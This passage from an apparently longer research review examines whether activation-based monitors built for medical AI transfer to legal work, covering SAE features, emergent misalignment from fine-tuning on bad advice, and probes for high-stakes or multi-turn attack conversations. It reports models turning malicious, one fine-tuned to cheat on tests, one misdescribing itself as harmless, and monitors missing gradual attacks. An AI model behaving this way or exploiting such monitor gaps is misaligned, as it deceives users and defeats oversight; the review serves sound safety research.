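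The classifiers trained on English also worked in Spanish, Russian and German, but their F1 was 15% to 20% lower than that of classifiers trained in the language itself. Translating the messages into English first worked no better than using the original text. In a small test, features from SAEs trained on text also helped classify photographs of food and flowers, much as Claude 3 Sonnet's features had responded to images.

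The two studies may disagree because of which tokens their classifiers read. Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifier used every token, but the probe they compared it with used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets when both methods read the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE classifiers could use all the tokens. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens. They also found that turning features into ones and zeros made no significant difference.

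Both studies also provide little evidence about moving from medicine to law. Translation changes nearly every word but mostly preserves what counts as toxic, while a move from triage to law can change what counts as a hazard even if the language stays the same. Gallifant and colleagues list transfer between domains as future work.

One result does favour single features. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a well-known grammar dataset in which 25% of the labels are wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. A feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate on those mislabelled sentences than a probe trained on the original labels, although the two were about equally accurate overall. A feature exists before anyone adds labels, so it can't learn the labellers' mistakes as a probe can. This could help in a hospital whose labels contain systematic errors, like those in the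 triage study by Basu and colleagues, where its program missed warnings written in the third person.

### What text to train the SAE on

Researchers disagree about whether the failures come from training SAEs on text that is too general. An SAE has a limited number of features, and common patterns use up many of them. O'Neill and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite a 2024 study by Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on ordinary text lacked features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. A general SAE might also lack a feature for a drug interaction or a filing deadline.

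O'Neill and colleagues propose training a separate SAE for each domain. They trained medical SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical text, and compared them with general SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance and had higher loss recovered.

The study also examined the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If a linear formula can predict this error from the activation, the SAE has probably missed features it could have represented. The general SAEs left more of this predictable error. If a hazard direction lies in that error, a monitor built on SAE features could not detect it, but an ordinary probe still could.

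The medical SAEs' features also look more useful to a clinician. Examples include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and loss of taste, whereas examples from a general SAE include the words "often", "get" and "used". The label "often" still had an F1 of 0.98, because F1 measures how well a label predicts when the feature fires, not whether the feature would help anyone identify a risk.

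The medical SAEs had an advantage because O'Neill and colleagues trained them and scored their features on the same collection of text. About 183,000 of the collection's roughly 195,000 examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The researchers also gave all the text the same layout so that the SAEs would not need many features for formatting. The results therefore don't show how well the SAEs would fit a nurse's note or a patient's message, let alone a contract. O'Neill and colleagues report no test on non-medical text.

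Koriagin and colleagues keep the general SAE and train a small second one to correct it. For a specialist text, the general SAE first produces its reconstruction x̂. The second SAE then learns to predict the remaining error, x − x̂. In use, the engineer adds the two outputs together:

corrected reconstruction = x̂ + ê

where ê is the second SAE's estimate of the error. When none of the second SAE's 1,024 features fire, ê is zero and the general SAE's output stays the same. Koriagin and colleagues compared this with retraining all of the general SAE's weights on specialist text. The table shows their results for the Qwen SAE and the United Nations debates.

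| | Explained variance on debates | Explained variance on general text | Features active per token on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.693 | 0.719 | 50 |
| With the correction | 0.774 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Fully retrained on debates | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |

Full retraining gives the best fit on the debates but greatly reduces the fit on everything else. After retraining on chemistry, the explained variance on general text was only 0.448, with 95 features active per token. A medical-only SAE might do at least as badly on legal text, since it would never have learned general features. The retrained SAEs also used more features to reconstruct unfamiliar text and still reconstructed it worse, so some features may have fired on text unrelated to their labels. In a law firm, a monitor built on such an SAE could produce many meaningless flags.

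The correction's failures would probably be harder to notice, because its features rarely fire on general text. This is also why it does so little harm there. If a hospital added a medical correction and built its monitor on the new features, the monitor might raise almost no flags on legal documents, even those that contained hazards. The correction would not change how well a monitor built on the original general features worked in law.

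Training a correction also takes a lot of text. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each subject and found that corrections trained on fewer than 100 million could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. The 50 million tokens that O'Neill and colleagues used would fall below that level, though the roughly 410 million tokens of hospital notes that Mu and Chen used would exceed it. A firm could add corrections for several subjects at once. When corrections for chemistry, Russian and the debates were all active, explained variance on the debates was 0.770, almost the same as with only one active.

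Neither paper tested whether a monitor transfers. Koriagin and colleagues, who included no medical text, checked that a correction leaves the description of general text as accurate as before, but that description can be accurate without containing a feature for legal hazards. For the law firm, the most relevant missing experiment is to build the same hazard monitor on a general SAE, a medical-only one and a corrected one, then apply all three to legal cases.

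### A clinical map and a legal map

Two studies from October 2026 looked for specialist concepts in general models, one in medicine and one in law. The medical study, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), used existing hospital billing codes to sort 8,617 discharge notes into 17 broad groups by main diagnosis, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. It then looked for SAE features that separated each group from the others in 11 open models.

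In law, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) used a list of 26 fact patterns that lawyers consider in trade secret disputes, such as the owner taking no security measures or a rival hiring away an employee with a bribe. One language model wrote short passages illustrating these patterns, a second labeled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. A human check of 220 passages confirmed 98.6% of the labels.

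| | Clinical concepts | Legal factors |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8,617 real discharge notes | 7,893 generated passages of two to four sentences |
| Concepts | 17 groups of diseases | 26 fact patterns in trade-secret disputes |
| Models | 11, from the Qwen and Gemma families | 3, from the same families |
| AUROC of the best single features | 0.80–0.92 in Qwen models, 0.70–0.90 in Gemma models | 0.86–1.00 |
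| AUROC of ordinary probes | 0.90–0.93 in ten of the models | 0.998–1.000 |

The legal scores are higher, but the task was probably much easier. Zhang and Ashley found that a classifier using only words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their probe results whether the probes detect a legal concept or the words that express it. The single features, too, may respond to phrases like "no access controls" rather than to the concept.

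Some of the features also seem too coarse for legal work. The list has separate patterns for information that someone could obtain by disassembling a product and information that the defendant did obtain that way, because the two favour the defendant for different reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 scored best on both patterns, with AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.951. A feature can score this well without telling the two apart, because most of the negative examples concern something else. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the two patterns had different best features. A monitor for missed deadlines would similarly have to distinguish a claim that could expire from one that already has.

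Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested what their features respond to by taking the ten best features for each disease group in the Qwen models and counting how many fired on other text. On average, 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten fired on the name of a diagnosis alone, and 0.3 to 0.6 fired on full notes from a neighbouring disease group. On sentences about geography, sports and food, the average was at most 0.016. They conclude that the features respond to a clinical narrative and not merely to medical words.

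The low number on neighbouring notes is good evidence that the features are specific, because those notes are as long as the originals. The finding that the features almost never fire outside medicine is less certain. The non-clinical texts were short, which gave the features fewer chances to fire, and none was a long document such as a contract. Even so, these features, like the medical features that Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected, would probably not fire on most legal documents, whether safe or unsafe.

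The clinical concepts did transfer within medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also combined each group's features into a single direction, which they call a concept centre. When they applied these centres unchanged to questions written by patients, the centres in the Qwen models kept 45% to 86% of their margin above chance. A centre with an AUROC of 0.90 on discharge notes would therefore score between 0.68 and 0.84 on patients' questions. Moving from a doctor's summary to a patient's question can thus remove more than half of that margin, even though both texts are about medicine.

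Combined directions may also be more stable than individual features. O'Neill and colleagues cite research showing that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new SAE on a medical version of a Qwen model, its directions for the 17 disease groups were similar to those from the original model's SAE, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835 (1 would mean identical directions). If a monitor has to keep working after its SAE is replaced, it may be safer to build it on a combined direction than on a single feature such as 20148.

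The concept centres also influence the models' behaviour, unlike the hazard features that failed to correct the triage model. Pushing a Qwen model's activations towards the correct disease group raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.04 to 0.08, though the effect was much smaller in the Gemma models. The centres were weaker as a guide to answer quality. A surgeon in training and a medical student compared pairs of answers to questions about muscles and bones. They preferred the answer with the higher activation in 56% of comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. In the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in activation, they preferred it in 76%.

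It is still unknown whether medicine and law share any of these features. The non-clinical texts in the medical study didn't cover law, and the negative examples in the legal study were neutral business passages and passages about other fact patterns on the list. Both studies include Qwen3-8B and take their Qwen SAEs from the same public collection, so running the clinical features on the legal passages, and the legal features on the clinical texts, would take little work.

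Even that comparison might miss a shared hazard feature, because the researchers searched for features that separate one disease group from another. A feature that fires on every serious problem would fire in all 17 groups, so it would rank low. The legal search also favours features specific to one fact pattern. To find a shared feature, researchers would need to compare hazardous with harmless cases in each field and see whether the same features stand out. They might be more likely to find one among features that describe how a model is behaving than among features that describe what a text is about. One candidate is the "misaligned persona" feature that OpenAI researchers found in models fine-tuned on bad advice.

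## Fine-tuning experiments with bad medical, legal and financial advice

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

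When fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a model's behaviour everywhere, it may do so through a single internal change. If training on bad medical, legal and financial advice all shifted a model's activations in the same direction, engineers could find that direction with medical data alone and use it to detect harmful answers in law or finance. Such a detector would target reckless or malicious advice, which is a different risk from the overlooked emergencies that the hospital's triage monitor is meant to catch.

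### The toxic persona feature

Wang's team at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Some of the obviously wrong answers were absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each domain, then asked the copies 44 questions likely to draw out bad behaviour, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. Training on wrong answers produced a similar degree of misalignment in all eight domains, slightly more when the errors were subtle, while training on correct answers produced none.

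To find out what had changed inside the models, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on general text. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most across nine misaligned models. They then added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

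The strongest of the ten features activates mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on prompts for a chatbot to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

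The rise in this feature's average activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever domain they had been fine-tuned on. The researchers had used some of the same models to find the feature, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But they also report that a single misaligned model is enough to bring the most relevant features to the top of the ranking. So an engineer who had only the model fine-tuned on bad health advice would probably have found a feature that also identifies the models fine-tuned on bad legal and financial advice.

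The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, when the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. When the bad data was subtly wrong health advice, misaligned answers appeared once it made up a quarter of the data. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests, although that model scored 0% for misalignment on the same questions.

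However, the models did not all change in the same way. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Adding the toxic persona direction led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas adding one of the sarcasm directions did reduce accuracy. An answer that leaves out a filing deadline is inaccurate but not toxic, so it might not activate the toxic persona feature.

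### How similar the directions are

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and others compared misaligned models without using SAEs. They calculated a direction for misalignment by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved their behaviour. The directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

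The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

a·b ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a·b multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions with 5,120 entries would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. The level to expect by chance is higher in real models, whose activations vary more along some directions than others. In a model of that width, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, put it at 0.11.

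Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the directions always agree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned copies of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The table gives the cosine between each pair of directions, averaged across the model's layers.

The last column estimates how well a monitor would work at each cosine. It assumes that a detector built for the target model would have an AUROC of 0.95 and that the activations are equally noisy in every direction. Under these assumptions, a detector borrowed from the other model would capture only a fraction of the difference between harmful and harmless answers, equal to the cosine.

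| Pair of fine-tuned models | Cosine similarity | AUROC of the borrowed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | 0.47 |

A detector could therefore move from medicine to finance with a modest loss, but it would be useless on the code model. These estimates are rough because real activations are noisier in some directions than in others. The same unevenness made the plain angle a limited guide to transfer in Ying and colleagues' experiments.

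Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also seem to use some of the same internal components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in a small Qwen model. They fine-tuned separate copies on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head pushed activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

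They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The top heads matter, though less in the medical model than in the others. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured how strongly the receiving model then favoured misaligned answers. Outputs from the financial model fully reproduced the effect of the medical model's own heads, but outputs from the medical model reproduced only about 59% of the effect of the financial model's own heads. The test used just nine prompts, so this difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real,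 transfer from medicine to finance would work less well than transfer from finance to medicine.

In all three datasets, people ask for advice and get bad answers. The shared heads could therefore reflect the form of the exchange as well as its harmfulness. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that their directions may partly encode content or style.

### Rewriting medical advice as code

Insecure code differs from medical advice in both subject and format. To separate the effects of the two, Li and colleagues rewrote their datasets in a different format but kept the content. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and some dietary supplements will affect their eligibility to give blood. The bad answer is that either one disqualifies them immediately and that they should avoid both for at least six months. The rewritten version presents the same facts as fields in a program,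 with names like "takes_dietary_supplement", and the model has to complete the code.

They did the same with another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, which consists of unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They then turned the insecure code into requests for advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The researchers conclude that data written as advice produce more misalignment than data written as code, and they attribute this to the evaluation questions, which look more like requests for advice.

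The rewritten datasets also let researchers compare a change of subject with a change of format. The table shows the average cosine between the direction from a Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary bad medical advice and the directions from three other versions.

| | Conversational format | Code format |
|---|---|---|
| Medical content | 1 (the same direction) | 0.46 |
| Unpopular tastes | 0.80 | −0.12 |

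Switching from dangerous medical advice to odd musical tastes lowered the cosine by 0.20, whereas rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered it by 0.54. This is good evidence that format explains much of the difference between the medical and insecure-code directions. It also suggests that some studies of transfer between domains, such as Vaddi and Vaddi's, may have measured changes of format. Subject also matters, because among the datasets in code format, changing the content from medicine to tastes lowered the cosine by a further 0.58.

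Noise may explain some of the low cosines. Each direction is an average over a model's misaligned answers, so it is less reliable when the model gives few of them. The rewritten data cause less misalignment, so directions from models trained on them are probably noisier, which would pull the cosines towards zero. Researchers could check this by splitting one model's misaligned answers in half and comparing the directions from the two halves.

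The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by noise alone. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The comparison does not include removing a random direction, so part of the increase could come from disturbing the model in any way.

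Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated domain from task more systematically. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to make 12 datasets. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each and tested it on all 12. Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, and the domain made less difference. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

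By this account, a tendency learned from bad medical advice would carry over more readily to legal advice than to summaries of medical records. The hospital's detector might therefore be more useful to a law firm whose assistant answers clients' questions than to one whose assistant summarises contracts. However, Askin and colleagues measured the models' answers, and a detector that reads activations may not show the same pattern.

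The model's activations before fine-tuning also give some indication of where misalignment will appear. Li and colleagues used these activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts from real chatbot users was from the average fine-tuning prompt. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to answer it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped up to 20 prompts at similar distances before calculating the correlation and used the best layer for each model, so the relationship for single prompts is presumably weaker.

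### The case for a direction that predates fine-tuning

Nadaf found more in common between code and other subjects by keeping the text the same. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious, so any difference in the model's activations on the response had to come from the description.

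He collected these differences in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions from each. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of directions, the domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets. When he removed the shared directions from the activations throughout a later fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added them to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

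These results support the idea that a model already has a general representation of recklessness, which fine-tuning then uses. But they come from one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. The overlap may also be partly due to the instructions, if they described the speaker in similar words in every domain. When Li and colleagues merely instructed models to be evil, the models' bad answers showed no consistent relationship with distance from the fine-tuning data, so instructions and fine-tuning may not change a model in the same way.

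The two sets of findings could both be right. Subtracting average activations captures every difference between misaligned and aligned answers, including style and topic. Two models could share a direction for recklessness while these other differences make their overall directions less similar, much as the vocabulary coordinate caused the probe's errors in the two-coordinate example. A monitor built only from medical answers would not show which part was shared.

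### Law, and detectors that score single answers

Li and colleagues did not include law in their comparison, but Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) did in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on six harmful datasets: medical, financial, legal, sports and security advice, and insecure code. Each resulting model answered the same 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and another language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

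The direction separating harmful from harmless answers in the medical model had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with the corresponding directions in the legal and security models. This is close to the 0.77 that Li and colleagues found between medicine and finance, and suggests that bad legal advice changes a model in much the same way as bad medical advice.

Weckauff and colleagues also came closer to testing an actual monitor. They trained a probe on each model's activations, averaged over each answer, to predict whether the answer was harmful. On the models they were trained on, the probes had an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.95, depending on the model and layer. When they applied each probe to the other five models, it did better than chance every time.

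Every model answered the same questions, so if the medical and legal models tended to give harmful answers to the same ones, a probe could succeed by recognising the question instead of the harm. Training the probe on one model's answers to half the questions and testing it on another model's answers to the other half would rule this out. The experiment varied the fine-tuning data but not the subject of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on medical conversations works on legal ones.

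The researchers showed each model descriptions of a harmless AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. The medical, financial and sports models chose the harmful one in 96% to 100% of trials. The legal model chose the harmless one every time, even though it had given at least one harmful answer to 92% of the 350 questions when each was asked ten times. A safety check that relied on asking the model about itself would therefore work after training on bad medical advice but fail after training on bad legal advice.

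It is unclear whether the subject of the data caused this difference. The medical, financial and sports data came from one research group, and the legal, security and insecure-code data came from another. The models that identified as harmful were exactly those fine-tuned on the first group's data, so the cause could instead be how each group wrote its examples.

### From altered models to ordinary mistakes

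Researchers made the models in these experiments misbehave by training them on bad answers, often thousands. The general signal may be weaker when bad answers make up less of the training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models on data that was half harmful medical, financial or sports advice and half ordinary chat. Only one of the six, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, showed emergent misalignment.

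An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given the change that fine-tuning made to one model's activations on an innocuous prompt, an oracle identified the training data as risky financial advice. Fine-tuning can evidently leave a detectable trace of its subject even when it causes little general misalignment. A monitor trained to detect such a trace in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might therefore be detecting the medical subject matter rather than misalignment.

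Most of the evidence also concerns whole models rather than individual answers. The toxic persona result compares a feature's average activity on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. A hospital or law firm could use this comparison to check a model fine-tuned on its own records before deploying it. But during a conversation with a client, there is no earlier version of the exchange to compare with, so the monitor has to flag problems from a single set of activations. A feature whose average activity perfectly separates two groups of models can still misclassify many individual answers.

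The toxic persona feature may not respond to honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on errors people had made naturally, including wrong solutions to maths problems and real software with security flaws. The feature was not very active in these models. Some gave misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent, and the researchers think this is probably a different effect. The triage assistant that misses an emergency hasn't been trained to give bad advice, so there is even less reason to expect the feature to respond to its errors.

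## Monitors applied to real conversations, live traffic and successor models

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on exam questions, short vignettes or specially written examples. A law firm's monitor would have to read whatever clients type or paste in, such as a whole contract, a message in Spanish or a conversation that runs for days. The firm may also run a different version of the hospital's model. Several studies have tested monitors under conditions like these, though mostly without changing the professional subject.

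### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This definition covers conversations about a possible heart attack or a legal claim that is about to expire, so in principle one probe could serve both a hospital and a law firm.

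GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. It invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message for each. Its instructions were to make the two messages as similar as possible. The messages vary in language, tone and length, and their topics include medicine, law and finance as well as pets and cooking.

The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at one layer. After comparing several designs, the researchers chose an attention probe, which learns two directions, q and v:

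score = Σ aⱼ(v·xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, v·xⱼ measures how serious the situation looks at that token, and aⱼ is the token's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score is an average that gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the decision.

McKenzie and colleagues then applied the probe to six existing datasets:

| Test set | Contents | Cases | How the probe did |
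|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, some with harmful requests | 2,984 | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 1,513 | AUROC of 0.90 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 | The only set where recall was not low at a 1% false positive rate |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | Probability estimates were unreliable, probably because the set is small |
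| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | Worse than every text-reading monitor |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | Many missed cases |

The probe's mean AUROC on these datasets was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new messages written by GPT-4o. This drop of about 0.08 is modest considering how much the length and style of the text changed. Given the two scores in the table, the other four datasets must average about 0.91.

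The results on medical reports are encouraging for a hospital, but they don't show that the probe transfers between subjects, because its training data already included medicine. None of the test sets is about law or finance. The closest examples are in ToolACE, where a model supplies trading information for a financial technology company. A request for a stock price looks routine, but an error could be expensive if someone trades on the answer. The probe missed many cases like this, where the stakes depended on the setting. A law firm would have the same problem if a client asked an ordinary question about a date on the day her claim expired.

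The training data could support a more direct test. It contains 457 messages on medical and wellness topics, 585 on legal topics and 310 on finance and business. Someone could train a probe on only the medical messages and test it on the others without labelling new data. The test would still use invented messages, but their format would be nearly constant across subjects.

GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. When the researchers labelled samples themselves, their labels matched GPT-4o's in 87% of cases and one another's in 78%. They had also balanced each set between high and low stakes and removed the cases that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which a monitor in real use would have to score.

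A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse than the probe on these datasets, but single words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also fail on requests that used ethical language, such as ones advocating "responsible money laundering". Such a probe might flag a client who mentions an emergency contact and miss one who calmly describes a fraud.

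Large language models that read the text ranked cases better than the probe did. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about the stakes, its mean AUROC was 0.929 according to one part of their paper and 0.970 according to another, both higher than the probe's. At a 1% false positive rate, the best text-reading monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the probe caught 43%. But the probe needed about a millionth of the computation, so they recommend it as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

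The researchers also found that further training on 32 labelled cases from a test set's own source noticeably raised the probe's AUROC, and that with more cases the probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Training on the synthetic data first still helped with 256 local cases. A firm that can label a few dozen messages could benefit from this, although the researchers did not give the text-reading models the same extra training.

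A high-stakes flag means that a conversation matters, whether or not the model has made a mistake. In a triage service, a large share of messages may deserve the flag, and the hospital would still need another check to find the replies that overlook an emergency. It would also need this check if it used the hazard probe of Basu and colleagues.

### Long inputs and conversations over several turns

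The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues shows how much a probe's design can matter when the form of the text changes. They trained their probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens and on conversations that gradually turned into requests for help with a cyberattack.

The designs differ in how they turn many token scores into one:

- The linear probe takes the average over the whole text.
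- The moving-average probe updates a running average at each token, giving half the weight to the new token's score and half to the previous average. It then takes the highest value reached.
- The attention probe uses a weighted average of the kind described above.
- The rolling-window probe calculates an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.

The table compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

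| Error rate | Linear | Moving average | Attention | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
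| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The moving average nearly solves the problem of missed attacks, but it flags three quarters of harmless conversations about security. Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely as a text gets longer. Suppose a harmless stretch of text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and that each stretch is independent. A text with N stretches then has a false alarm probability of

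1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

If each stretch of text independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% for 1,000 stretches and 63% for 100,000. Averaging scores across stretches can hide a dangerous clause in a long contract, but a probe that takes the maximum score may flag nearly every long contract.

The attention probe's results show why medical scores may be a poor guide to choosing a monitor's design. On short prompts, the attention probe beat the ordinary linear probe in every respect. It was also among the best designs in separate tests on other subjects, where the training and test cases came from the same dataset. But it missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs. A hospital that compared designs using only short patient messages could therefore choose one that would fail on contracts purely because of their length.

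Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced those misses to 1.3%, but took 22 times the computing resources. The rolling-window probe came close to that rate without long training examples. Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar ways of picking out the highest scores.

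The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, three times its miss rate on short attacks. This may be partly because no ten-token stretch of such an attack has to look suspicious. A legal conversation can have the same structure. A client might give the date of an accident in her first message and the state where it happened in her sixth, and a reader needs both to work out the filing deadline.

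More training data might help, since the training set included only 41 attack conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable design and varied training data. The figures for harmless conversations are also imprecise. They differ by multiples of about 1.6 percentage points, which suggests there were only 61 such conversations.

In the paper's results, one variant of the rolling-window probe had a higher overall weighted error (2.50%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). These results don't support the paper's claim that the variant outperformed all the language models. Sending the chosen probe's least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

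### Other languages and other forms of dialogue

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI tested how monitors handle changes in language and conversational form. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for several kinds of restricted content, and built monitors for harassment and violence from the activations of a version of GPT-4o.

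They compared three methods. The first was an ordinary probe on the last token of the passage. The second was a probe on SAE features, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage. In the third, "prompted probing", they added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the last token of the combined text. Processing the question takes extra computation, so prompted probing saves less compute than probes usually do.

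Prompted probes kept their accuracy relatively well when trained on English and tested on other languages. SAE probes did worse in the other languages than ordinary probes that had been equally accurate in English. SAE features also transferred poorly in the language tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic messages in one of four languages worked about as well on the other three. However, GPT-4o wrote the messages in all four languages by the same procedure, so they may have resembled one another more than messages from real speakers would.

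The three methods performed more similarly when Tillman and Mossing changed the conversational form. It is unclear which change they tested, because they write in the main text that they trained on conversations, but in a figure caption that they trained on single prompts and tested on conversations. The difference matters to a firm that has only single messages to train on. In the tests of both language and form, the two groups of test passages may also differ in difficulty, and some monitors scored higher on the unfamiliar group.

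Prompted probing might adapt to a new subject, because the firm could reword the question to ask about a neglected deadline. The firm would then have to test whether the old probe still worked with the new question. Tillman and Mossing trained a separate probe for each kind of content, and violence means much the same thing in any language. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a move from medical to legal hazards.

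### When the model itself changes

The hospital and the law firm may run different models trained from the same base model, the version before a developer trains it to chat or reason. Further training changes the activations, so a probe could fail on a new model even on the same text.

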